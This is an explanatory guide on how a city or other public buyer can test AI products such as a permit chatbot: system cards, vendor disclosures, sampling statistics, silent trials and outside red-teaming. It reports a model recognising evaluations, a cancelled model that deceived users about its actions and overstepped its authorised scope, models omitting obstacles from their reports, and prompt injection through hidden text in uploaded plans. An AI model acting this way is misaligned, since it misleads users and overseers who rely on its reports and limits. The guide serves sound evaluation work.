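The space given to each topic in the GPT-6 Astra card reflects the developer's concerns more than the city's. The card has about one page on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and nearly thirty on monitorability, which is whether people or programs can detect misbehaviour by watching the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Monitorability matters a great deal for agents that work unsupervised for hours, but a city choosing a permit chatbot would probably have preferred more on wrong answers.

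A model can also behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested, and the test then overstates how well it will behave in use. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for chain-of-thought reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. It reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while most alignment results (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want) stayed about the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is a judgement, and nobody has measured the size of the effect, but he is right that an unchanged score is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test more often.

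Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The timing matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly on a new one.

Developers also infer some results instead of measuring them again. Anthropic, another leading AI company, based part of its risk finding for Claude Opus 5 on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5 (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying signs. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating months of work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

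### Results that stop or delay a release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October, because of the results of its own tests. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects and not reliable enough to release.

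One was deception. The model did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", where the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. A permit agent with both faults might submit an application that the resident had only wanted to draft, then report that it had saved the draft. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, gives a more sensational account, in which the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Jain's account, in which the model gave users false reports, matters more to a buyer.

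Both faults can appear in ordinary work, without a malicious user. GPT-6.1 Astra would have ranked above the model it was meant to replace on a leaderboard of completed tasks.

Other bad results have led to delays or repairs. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it slowed the release to add safety testing, as Axios reports, and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also paused internal work with the model wherever security controls fell short of its new requirements. After finding that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened with GPT-6.2, the company adjusted what the models would refuse and released them. Outside testers can also prompt repairs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness in an early variant that OpenAI corrected after hearing of it.

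OpenAI also reported that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A similar honesty problem was one reason OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it released the GPT-6.2 models and disclosed the result. There may be a good reason for the different decisions, since one decline in honesty may have been much larger than the other, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a second fault. But OpenAI itself designs the test, sets the passing mark and decides how to respond to a failure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal compliance, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

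The cancellation is therefore good evidence that internal testing can stop a release even when the model is more capable and the launch is weeks away. It is weaker evidence that testing would stop the next release, when a competitor may be further ahead. It also shows why the models described in system cards look better than the full set of models developers train, since developers normally publish cards only for models they decide to release.

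Buyers should check model names carefully. In October OpenAI did release a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same tests for it. A vendor whose brochure mentions "GPT-6.1" may not be selling the model that failed, and "tested by OpenAI" does not identify which system card applies.

### Products built on someone else's model

The permit vendor probably licensed its model and built the chatbot around it. The developer tested the model before that, so its tests cannot show whether the vendor's instructions make the chatbot say yes too readily.

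Even small changes around a model can alter the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that, with this later model, the system automatically sends many queries on those subjects to less capable models if the safeguards flag them. If the permit chatbot ran on Fable 5.2, a weaker model than the one in the brochure might answer a question about permits for a laboratory that stores pathogens.

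Vendors often know little about the models they license. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed companies that sell AI to American local governments. Many vendors could not describe the original training data or the model's internals because the developer had not told them. Some presented themselves as integrators rather than creators, and stressed that performance depends on the customer's data and how staff use the product.

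This is a fair explanation for why a vendor can't describe the training data, but it doesn't excuse missing performance results. A vendor can put 500 permit questions to its own product and count the wrong answers without access to the model's internals. If it doesn't, the complete product may not have been tested by anyone, because the developer tested the model in general and the vendor assumed that was enough.

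### From model cards to fact sheets

Researchers proposed standard documents for AI models before chatbots were common. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) proposed that each model come with a short statement of its intended uses and measured performance, including results for different groups of people. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposed similar documents for training data. In 2019 researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets for AI services, modelled on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. System cards developed from the same idea but are much longer.

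Developers first wrote these documents to describe their own work. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments founded in 2023, turned the idea into a questionnaire that public buyers can give to vendors. The questionnaire, called the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions on topics including the system's design, training data, performance and intended use. Hundreds of vendors have used it, and the coalition has grown to more than 600 public bodies. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry. Its staff and volunteers mainly check that the answers are complete, and leave each government to judge their accuracy and quality.

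### What 39 vendors' sheets disclosed

Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some with restricted access. Two reviewers with expertise in AI governance scored the answers separately, then resolved their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that rates disclosure as minimal (1), partial (2) or substantive (3). The team also held 19 interviews, nine with people at vendors and ten with public officials, lasting about 20 hours in total.

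Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score. One vendor said it had used "tens of thousands of images" but didn't say what they showed. Ten sheets got a 2, usually for naming the type of data. One of these described a permit review tool trained on old project files from municipal permitting departments, but didn't say which municipalities. If their building rules differ from the city's, the tool might give wrong answers with high confidence.

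Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no number for it. A vendor might name word error rate, which measures mistakes in transcribed speech, without giving the rate. Vendors that did report a score typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not run the same test on a competing product.

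When asked about performance, some vendors cited a business benefit instead. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Buyers have good reason to want that figure, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

These numbers measure only what vendors disclosed. A vendor that left an answer blank may still have test results that it shows privately to serious customers. The vendors had also chosen to join a coalition for responsible purchasing, so the wider market may well disclose less. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which might have made them lenient, but this seems a minor worry because the results reflect poorly on the coalition's own form.

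### Why vendors leave the answers out

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they expected anything they wrote to a government to become public. American public records laws allow anyone, including a competitor, to request such documents, and small firms without legal departments were particularly nervous about this. Vendors also regarded their instructions to the model and their methods of adapting it as trade secrets, and one called its methods "our edge".

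Many vendors also saw the FactSheet as advertising. The registry lets potential customers browse products, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Listing a product's known weaknesses seems a poor way to attract those customers. Some buyers encouraged vendors to treat the FactSheet as advertising. A finance specialist at a small city, for example, reported caring only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

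Concern about trade secrets is a reasonable ground for withholding prompts and methods, but much less so for test results. A vendor can disclose that its chatbot got 43 of 500 permit questions wrong without helping anyone copy it. The more serious obstacle is that a vendor admitting to an 8.6% error rate may lose the sale to one that claims "high accuracy" and gives no figure. One vendor's honesty can't fix this, but a buyer can by requiring the same figures from every bidder.

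Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful, provided buyers treat it as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". That answer gives little detail, but the city can then ask who does the reviewing, how many cases each person handles in an hour, and how often they overrule the system. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it, and the two could then work on the problem. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest combining them with methods such as independent audits, pilots in a restricted setting and direct testing.

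This advice is sensible, but the evidence for the conversation is limited. The interviews show that officials and vendors value it, though the study did not follow purchases to see whether the follow-up questions led to better information or better choices. The conversation also depends on a buyer who knows what to ask and is willing to walk away from the purchase. Small towns might gain more from a form with fields for specific numbers instead of an open text box.

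### Reading "90% response accuracy based on internal testing"

One of the 39 FactSheets contained the claim "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". That is better than a blank, but if the permit vendor made the same claim, the city would still know very little about how often residents will get a correct answer, even if the claim were true. The invented figures below show what such a claim can leave out.

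The city should first ask which questions the vendor used. If the vendor's engineers wrote them, they may be clearer and easier than real ones. If the engineers also used them to improve the chatbot, the score partly measures how well they fixed those particular questions. The mix matters too. Suppose the chatbot gets 98% of simple questions right and 58% of difficult ones. With 80% simple questions, its overall accuracy is:

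0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

If only half of the questions this city's residents ask are simple, because they look up the simple things online, the same chatbot's accuracy falls to 78%.

The vendor also doesn't report how many questions it asked. If it asked 50 and the chatbot got 45 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 900 right out of 1,000, it runs from about 88% to 92%. Even the narrower range accounts only for chance in which questions were picked, and does not correct for questions that are unlike the city's.

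"Response accuracy" also needs a definition. The vendor may have counted an answer as correct if it mentioned the right form, even if it gave the wrong fee. The judge may have been a permit officer, a salesperson or another AI model. How the vendor counts unanswered questions can make a particularly large difference. If the chatbot declines 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 of the other 800 right, its accuracy is 90% on the questions it answered but 72% on all the questions. Declining is often the right response, so the city needs both figures.

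The score also needs to be compared with a baseline, the result the city would get without the product. If experienced clerks answer 97% of the same questions correctly, the chatbot is worse than the clerks, though it may still be worthwhile when the counter is closed. If residents now find the right answer on the city's website 60% of the time, the chatbot is a large improvement. A trivial baseline can be revealing as well. If the right answer to 90% of the test questions is "yes, you need a permit", a program that always says yes would also score 90%.

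Finally, the city should ask to see the errors. At 20,000 questions a year, 90% accuracy means about 2,000 wrong answers. Staff may be able to tolerate these if most only send residents to the wrong web page, but if 50 tell someone that removing a load-bearing wall needs no permit, the city has a serious problem that the average would not show. The errors may also cluster among people who write in Spanish or ask about older buildings. A buyer can learn a lot by reading the wrong answers, and can get through the first hundred in an afternoon.

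A developer can honestly report a figure from internal testing that measures the wrong thing, as Epic did for its first sepsis model.

A more useful version of the claim might read: "In March 2026 we drew 1,000 questions at random from those asked at two cities' permit counters and used none of them in development. Two permit officers judged 90% of the answers correct and complete. The chatbot declined to answer 4% of the questions and got 6% wrong. The cities' own websites answered 71% correctly. We attach all 60 wrong answers, nine of which would have led someone to build illegally." The claim would also name the model and its version. None of this reveals how the vendor built the product, and a vendor that has done the test properly should be able to supply the information within a day or two.

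## What can a buyer test before signing?

Even the most complete vendor statement describes questions that came from somewhere else. Before signing, the city can ask the chatbot its own residents' questions, connect it to a copy of the permit software and watch clerks use it. These tests require the vendor's cooperation and some staff time, but not access to the model's internals.

### Why a model's score does not carry over to the product

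According to *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, a model that tops a leaderboard can still fail once a vendor combines it with specialised data, filters and document search.

Suppose the permit chatbot's model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right page of the rulebook in front of it, but the product's search finds that page only 85% of the time. If the model always fails without the page, the chatbot's accuracy is:

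0.85 × 95% = 81%

Even a perfect model could not raise this figure above 85%, so the vendor would do better to fix the search. A product can also outperform its model alone, since a model is unlikely to get this city's fence fees right without the fee schedule.

The failures also depend on the product. In Singapore AISI's example of hallucination, a general model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. An agent might pay the wrong refund, or report a refund it never made. A public benchmark can therefore help the city draw up a shortlist, but the city has to test the product itself.

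### Four places to look for failures

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, offers four frameworks for planning tests of AI models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operations. They are guidance for military programmes, but the same four categories work just as well for a permit desk.

| Framework | What the city could test | A failure it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers to permit questions when the right rule is supplied | The model misreads a table of fees |
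| Systems integration | The chatbot joined to the document search and permit software | It quotes last year's fee schedule |
| Human-systems integration | Clerks and residents using it | Clerks approve wrong drafts without reading them |
| Operational | The whole service under ordinary conditions | Residents ask about things nobody planned for |

Testing the layers separately helps testers find the cause of an error. If the model answers correctly when a tester pastes in the right rule, but the chatbot gets the same question wrong, the fault is probably in the search or the vendor's instructions.

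The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, has a section on the frameworks. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and the contract. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which measures whether typical users can do the job with the system in the place where they will work.

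With aircraft, the US Air Force traditionally finished the first kind of test before starting the second. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that this separation doesn't work for AI, because a deployed model will certainly meet conditions missing from its training data, and engineers will keep retraining it. A buyer can still run the cheap tests before the expensive ones, as long as it expects to go back and repeat some.

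### The task, the unacceptable failures and the measures

The city should first write down the chatbot's job in enough detail to test. "Answer questions about permits" is too vague. If the job is to "answer written questions about permits for houses and small extensions, in English or Spanish, and pass everything else to a clerk", a tester knows what to ask and when the chatbot should decline.

The city then lists the failures it will not accept, however well the chatbot performs on average. Singapore AISI suggests working through what the system can do, how each ability could go wrong, which safeguards cover that, and what happens if a safeguard fails. For the permit chatbot, the list might include revealing another applicant's details, telling someone that structural work needs no permit, and claiming to have submitted an application when it has not.

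Deciding what to test takes longer than it sounds. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's account of a Singaporean pilot that tested 17 real applications, calls it "a non-trivial exercise". The companies involved cared most about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and harmful content.

Each item then needs a measure. For ordinary questions, the city could sort answers into correct and complete, declined, wrong, and dangerously wrong. It should also record the response time and the cost per answer, because people may not use an accurate chatbot that takes a minute to reply. Which errors matter most depends on the job. Singapore AISI notes that a hiring tool may need to avoid missing good candidates, while a content filter may need to avoid removing harmless posts.

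If the product takes actions, the tester has to check the records as well as the conversation. For example, if the chatbot confirms an inspection for Tuesday, the tester should check that it appears in the inspection calendar. An open-ended agent may have several acceptable ways to make the booking, so it makes more sense to check the result than to require a particular sequence of steps.

Human graders are the most reliable, according to Singapore AISI, but they are slow. Another AI model can grade thousands of answers, though its verdicts may vary between runs and it may share the biases of the system under test. At two minutes an answer, a permit officer can grade 300 answers in ten hours. For a purchase of this size, the city should probably have two officers grade the same answers.

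### Cases from the buyer's own records

The best test questions are the ones residents have already asked. The city could draw 300 at random from last year's emails and counter notes, and have experienced officers agree on the right answers. A random draw keeps the natural mix of easy and difficult questions. Rare but serious cases, such as load-bearing walls, should go in a separate set with its own score, because adding fifty of them to the random sample would mean the overall accuracy no longer reflected that mix.

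Organisations that test seriously normally seem to build a test for each job. The testers in the Singaporean pilot rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark questions except to check public-facing products for harmful content. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, draws on that pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. This is good evidence of what practitioners find workable, but it doesn't show that the products they tested later failed less often.

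Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, has published some of the most detailed advice on testing with local data. Its *Report on quality assurance* (2025) covers the process from deciding whether a health service needs AI to running it. In the chapter on testing, *Clinical validation*, the directorate warns that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, does not mean the product will work well on a particular hospital's patients, equipment and examination routines. It advises hospitals to test on their own representative data and to look for groups of patients whom the system serves badly. A hospital that finds such groups must plan how to care for them properly.

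US approval leaves a similar gap. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers searched for published trials and registrations covering 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

The agreed answers may themselves be unreliable. Pathologists often disagree about the same slide, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends settling the reference answer by expert consensus, further laboratory tests or, where possible, what later happened to the patient. Similarly, if two permit officers disagree on 20 of the 300 questions, the city's rulebook may be unclear on those points, and the city should resolve them before marking a vendor wrong on any of them.

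**Competing bidders** must get the same chance. Helsedirektoratet's *Rating the offered AI systems* (2025) suggests running the offered products on the organisation's existing data, if the suppliers agree, and treating all suppliers equally. A hospital that has fully tested one company's product before the competition opens may have to give the others the same information and a similar opportunity to demonstrate their products, which can take a long time. A city that ran an informal trial with one vendor in the spring could have this problem by autumn. It can avoid most of the problem by giving every bidder the same documents, preparation time and 30 practice questions. The city keeps the scored questions secret, and its officers grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them.

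Personal data complicates the use of real records. Norwegian hospitals need a legal basis and an exemption from confidentiality before they use patient records for validation. They can get the exemption if the purpose is to check that care stays as good or improves. If the supplier handles the data on the hospital's behalf, the two must sign a data processing agreement first. The city's lawyers will need to check local rules, but removing names and addresses is a sensible start almost anywhere. The right answer about a fence may depend on the address, so officers can swap in an invented applicant on a similar plot and check that the answer still holds.

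### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the city asks 300 questions and the chatbot never gives a dangerous answer. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 300 questions to have missed it. If the chatbot fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

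(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean tests the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

| Clean tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 54 | 5.4% | 540 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first two rows appear in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of an automatic evaluator that made no false admissions in 20 independent checks. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate of up to 20%, so an upper bound of 13.9% was good enough. They claimed only that the rate was below their limit under those conditions, not that the evaluator never makes such errors. A city can report its own results in the same way.

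The test is still useful if one of the 300 answers is dangerous. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the city has an example to investigate.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and that the graders notice every failure. Each assumption can break:

- If the 300 questions are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, the city may have little more than 30 independent tests, and the bound is nearer 10%.
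- If graders notice only half of the dangerous answers, a clean result allows a rate of about 2%.
- If the vendor fixes the failures and reruns the same questions, a clean second run shows that the fixes worked on those questions. The bound needs fresh ones.
- If someone is attacking the chatbot, the rule says nothing useful about the risk, because an attacker hunts for the question that works and then repeats it.

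Testing several bidders makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. If five such chatbots compete, the chance that at least one does so is about 22%. A city that chooses a product because it had no failures should test it again on new questions.

The same question can also get different answers on different days. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by running each prompt 20 times with different random settings and having a larger model judge whether each reply was a refusal. A single run matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of how often a given prompt fails stabilised after about 20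 to 50 tries. The exact figures may not apply to a current product, but repeating questions takes little effort. The city can ask each ordinary question once and each question about a dangerous topic twenty times. The repeats improve the estimate for that question, but they do not count as new questions in the 3/n rule.

A buyer's tests cannot rule out very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed scoring rule and any limit on the number of tests, some failure rates are so low that a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter scoring rule can help by counting events that happen more often. The city might count every wrong statement about structural work, including those a builder would probably spot, rather than only those that could bring down a house.

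Adding more questions also doesn't help if the model detects the test and behaves more carefully, because every question then measures that careful behaviour. This is one reason to move from prepared questions to real ones.

### Running it where nobody sees the answers

After the prepared questions, the city can try a silent run, as the four health systems did with the old sepsis model. Hospitals also call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that these trials have received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical evaluations.

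*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a service in Britain's NHS did this with chest X-rays, using anonymised data. Because the AI could not affect any patient's treatment, local managers were able to approve the work as a service evaluation. The team used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

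The city could do something similar for two weeks with almost no technology. After answering each emailed question, a clerk would paste the question into the chatbot and save the reply. At 20,000 questions a year, this would produce about 770 current cases that the vendor didn't choose. It would also show whether the chatbot slows down on Monday mornings.

*High Time for Pathology AI* says a silent run can assess things such as accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, speed and compatibility with local data. A silent run cannot directly show that staff save time. It is also a weaker test for a chatbot, because the resident never sees the reply and so cannot answer a follow-up question. A chatbot that sensibly asks "Is the wall load-bearing?" would therefore look unhelpful.

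Hospitals have no settled method for this either. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, say that medical AI has a major gap in local evidence of performance, fairness and safety. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found that silent trials have no clear guidelines and that hospitals run and measure them very differently. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a hospital ran a silent trial unless the buyer also knows how long the trial lasted and what the hospital measured.

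### Joining it to the software and the staff

The next test connects the chatbot to a copy of the city's systems. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the product the same way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory in an isolated environment, so that a mistake cannot affect live records. The copy matters a great deal when the product can act, because testing on the live system could put 300 test applications in the real permit queue.

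Testers should deliberately try to make the system fail. They can take the inspection calendar offline and see whether the chatbot tells the user that it could not make a booking. They can make the payment system return a garbled fee, or start a new session on a shared library computer and check that the last resident's address no longer appears. Many of these faults are unrelated to the model's ability, and a set of written questions would miss all of them.

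If clerks will check the chatbot's drafts before sending them, the city can test the clerks too. It can give several of them drafts with planted errors and count how many errors they catch. If 10% of drafts are wrong and clerks catch 70% of the errors, about 3% of the answers that go out will be wrong. Experienced clerks working alone made errors on 3% of questions in the earlier example, so accuracy would stay about the same and the city would have to justify the purchase by the time saved. It can measure that by timing clerks on similar questions with and without the drafts.

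Clerks will probably catch fewer errors once the novelty wears off and the queue is long. A test on a quiet afternoon, with clerks who know that someone has planted errors, overstates how many they will catch in daily use.

A pilot is the closest a buyer can get to an operational test before it commits. The city might open the chatbot to residents for four weeks, for fence and shed permits only, with the counter still open and an officer reading the conversations every day. The city needs a short agreement for the pilot, separate from the main contract, so that it can run the test before committing to buy.

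### The results that would end the purchase

The city should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results. Otherwise, a project team that has spent three months with a vendor it likes may accept a score of 78% when the threshold should have been 85%. Singapore AISI recommends two kinds of threshold. Any unacceptable failure found in testing requires a fix and another test. Where no absolute standard exists, the buyer can compare the product with human performance, an earlier version or similar systems.

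For the permit chatbot, the rules might be:

- The city stops if the chatbot reveals another person's data, unless the vendor finds the cause and the product passes a new test.
- It stops if fewer than 85% of answers in the random sample are correct and complete, or if the existing website does better.
- It stops if clerks using the drafts send out more wrong answers than clerks working alone.
- It stops if the product costs more per correct answer than the staff time it saves.

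The percentages here are invented, and another city could reasonably choose others. Demanding a perfect score can reject a chatbot that is much safer than the alternatives. For example, a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions would fail a "no failures in 300" rule about 26% of the time. That is a good reason to reserve the strictest rules for harms that the city cannot undo, and to let the vendor fix a fault and try again on fresh questions.

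After the purchase, the same rules can tell the city when to retire the product, which CDAO also wants organisations to plan for.

### When the vendor refuses, or changes the model

Some vendors will not allow a test because they may worry about the cost, or about a competitor seeing the results. The city can offer to keep the results confidential, or to bring its questions to the vendor's office and watch the product answer them. If testing before signature is impossible, Helsedirektoratet suggests a clause that lets the buyer terminate the contract if the system performs worse than expected on the buyer's own data. This is weaker than a test beforehand, since the city will have started to rearrange its work, but much better than having no protection. The contract can also give the city the right to test the product and to be told about changes. If a vendor refuses all three of a test, a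 demonstration and an exit clause, the city should probably buy from someone else.

Updates are harder to deal with, because a test result applies only to the version the city tested. Helsedirektoratet advises repeating validation, in full or in part, whenever the supplier releases a new version. In an earlier work plan, *Initiated*, it listed how to validate new versions of products already in use as a question that still needed clearer guidance.

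The city should keep a set of test questions and rerun the same questions after every change to the product. Suppose the old and new versions both answer 300 questions. The new one gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the city should read the 12 new errors and test both versions on more questions before accepting or rejecting the update. It should also replace some of the questions each year and keep them all secret from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to them.

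A buyer also needs to rerun the tests when the rulebook changes, because even an unchanged chatbot may then be wrong about every fee the council has just raised.

### What a small buyer can still do

A town with one permit clerk cannot do most of this, and may have nobody who has tested software before. Singapore AISI recommends that testers with few resources start with a small, focused set of cases. A test of sixty questions takes an afternoon and will usually expose a bad product, because a fault that affects one answer in twenty has about a 95% chance of showing up at least once. But if the chatbot answers all sixty correctly, the town can only put the error rate below about 5%, which does not establish that the product is safe.

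The town can also use other people's work. Helsedirektoratet's *Assessing the quality of an AI system* advises buyers to ask suppliers how they tested the product and whether they used independent data, and to talk to organisations that already use it. Norway has a national database of small local health technology assessments, which lists contacts for the completed ones. A town clerk elsewhere may have only a list of the vendor's customers to call, and should try to speak to one the vendor did not suggest.

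Free software helps with part of the testing. Helsedirektoratet's *Relevant sources for phase 5* points hospitals to an open-source tool for validating AI models locally from Epic, the maker of the sepsis model. A hospital still has to supply its own records and know the right answers for them.

Another buyer's test result is more useful when the two buyers are alike. Helsedirektoratet accepts lighter testing where an institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable procedures has already validated the system. For permit chatbots, the equivalent institution would be a town with similar building rules that runs the same version with the same settings. Helsedirektoratet wants more testing where the system will act with high autonomy.

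Towns can also pool their tests. If five towns each ask 60 different questions and find no dangerous answers, the 300 clean results put an upper bound of 1% on the average failure rate across the five. Each town's own 60 results can rule out only a rate above about 5%, so a fault confined to the town with the oldest rulebook could remain hidden. For pooling to work, each town needs to record the product version, how it chose its questions and every wrong answer, and to check before signing that the contract lets it share these records.

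## How do outside firms test an AI product?

A town that cannot test a product itself can use an outside firm that specialises in testing AI. The firm brings attack tools and experience with other products, but it knows less about permits than the town and less about the software than the vendor, so it spends much of its time getting information from both.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of such work. It describes the Singaporean pilot, in which 16 specialist testers worked on 17 real applications, including an airport chatbot, a bank's email generator and a hospital tool that summarises medical reports. All but one of the applications were already live, seven of those in beta or with a limited group of users. The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the published findings cover methods, effort and obstacles, but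 not how many of the products did well.

### From scope to retest

Suppose the city and the permit vendor bring in a testing firm for three weeks. They first agree on the **scope**, a written statement of what the firm will test. It might include the current version of the chatbot, in English and Spanish, and its handling of uploaded site plans, but exclude the payment system, which another company runs.

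Testers can set the scope by starting from a long list of known AI risks and removing those that don't apply, which helps if a regulator later asks for reasons. Or they can start with whatever would hurt the city and its residents most. Testers of two public-facing chatbots in the pilot took this second approach, which is often faster, but someone may have to justify the choices afterwards. The final report needs to show the scope so readers can tell whether the payment system passed or was never tested.

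The firm then needs **access** to the system. At the lowest level, it reads documents about the system or types in questions as a resident would. At the highest level, called white-box access, it can examine the model's inner workings. The permit vendor probably cannot offer white-box access to a model it licenses, but it can supply its own instructions to the model, the logs of the document search and a private copy of the product.

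In the pilot, confidentiality and security rules restricted what some testers could see of the test data, the instructions and even the application. Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install on a client's network within a few weeks. These testers could still work from outside the network if the application accepted remote connections or the client could safely send them records.

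Before attacking anything, the firm writes a **threat model**, which lists who might misuse the system, what they want and what they can reach. For the permit chatbot, the firm might list a builder who wants a false confirmation, a neighbour looking for someone's address and a clerk with a grudge. In the pilot, the operators of Checkmate, a service that checks suspicious messages, worried that scammers would get it to label a fraud as genuine. Their tester, Advai, learned how each step of the service passed work to the next, which an outsider who knew only the chat window would have had to guess, and used this to refine its attacks.

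Testers usually combine several methods. They simulated unusual situations for ten of the pilot's applications, used application-specific data for nine, red-teamed seven and ran standard benchmarks on five. Two testers examined Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval made thousands of hostile attempts to get it to produce six kinds of harmful content. Guardrails AI generated large numbers of realistic questions from different kinds of invented traveller, and looked for false statements, offensive replies and refusals to answer questions that the chatbot should have answered.

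Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took several hundred hours. The most common difficulty was getting good test data, reported for 13 of the 17 applications.

Some of the most useful tests check the steps inside a product as well as its final output. Changi General Hospital's tool extracts facts from medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for a check. The hospital first planned to compare the final output with a doctor's answer. Its tester, Softserve, also compared the extracted facts with the correct ones and separately tested the recommendation against the decision tree in the medical guideline. Checking the facts matters because a summary can score well overall and still be useless if it gives the wrong number of polyps.

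To grade the results, testers used an AI model as a judge for 14 of the applications and people for 13, often to check the AI judge. This check matters most when few attacks succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the AI judge catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 that failed. It will flag about 38 attacks as successful, giving a rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 2%. A person who reads all 38 conversations can remove the false alarms, but the two missed successes are among the other 962. A random sample of 100 of those has only about a one in five chance of including either.

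The firm then writes a private report. For each finding, the vendor needs the conversation, the version and settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the likely consequence for a resident. A finding such as "The chatbot confirmed an unpaid fee in 7 of 100 doctored site plans" is more useful to an engineer than "The chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection" because the engineer can try to reproduce it.

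After the vendor fixes the product, the firm should retest it with the old attacks and with new ones. If the vendor has blocked white text on a white background, the attacks in all 100 original plans may now fail, while pale grey text still works. The firm should also upload some harmless site plans, since a chatbot that rejects every upload would pass the security test too.

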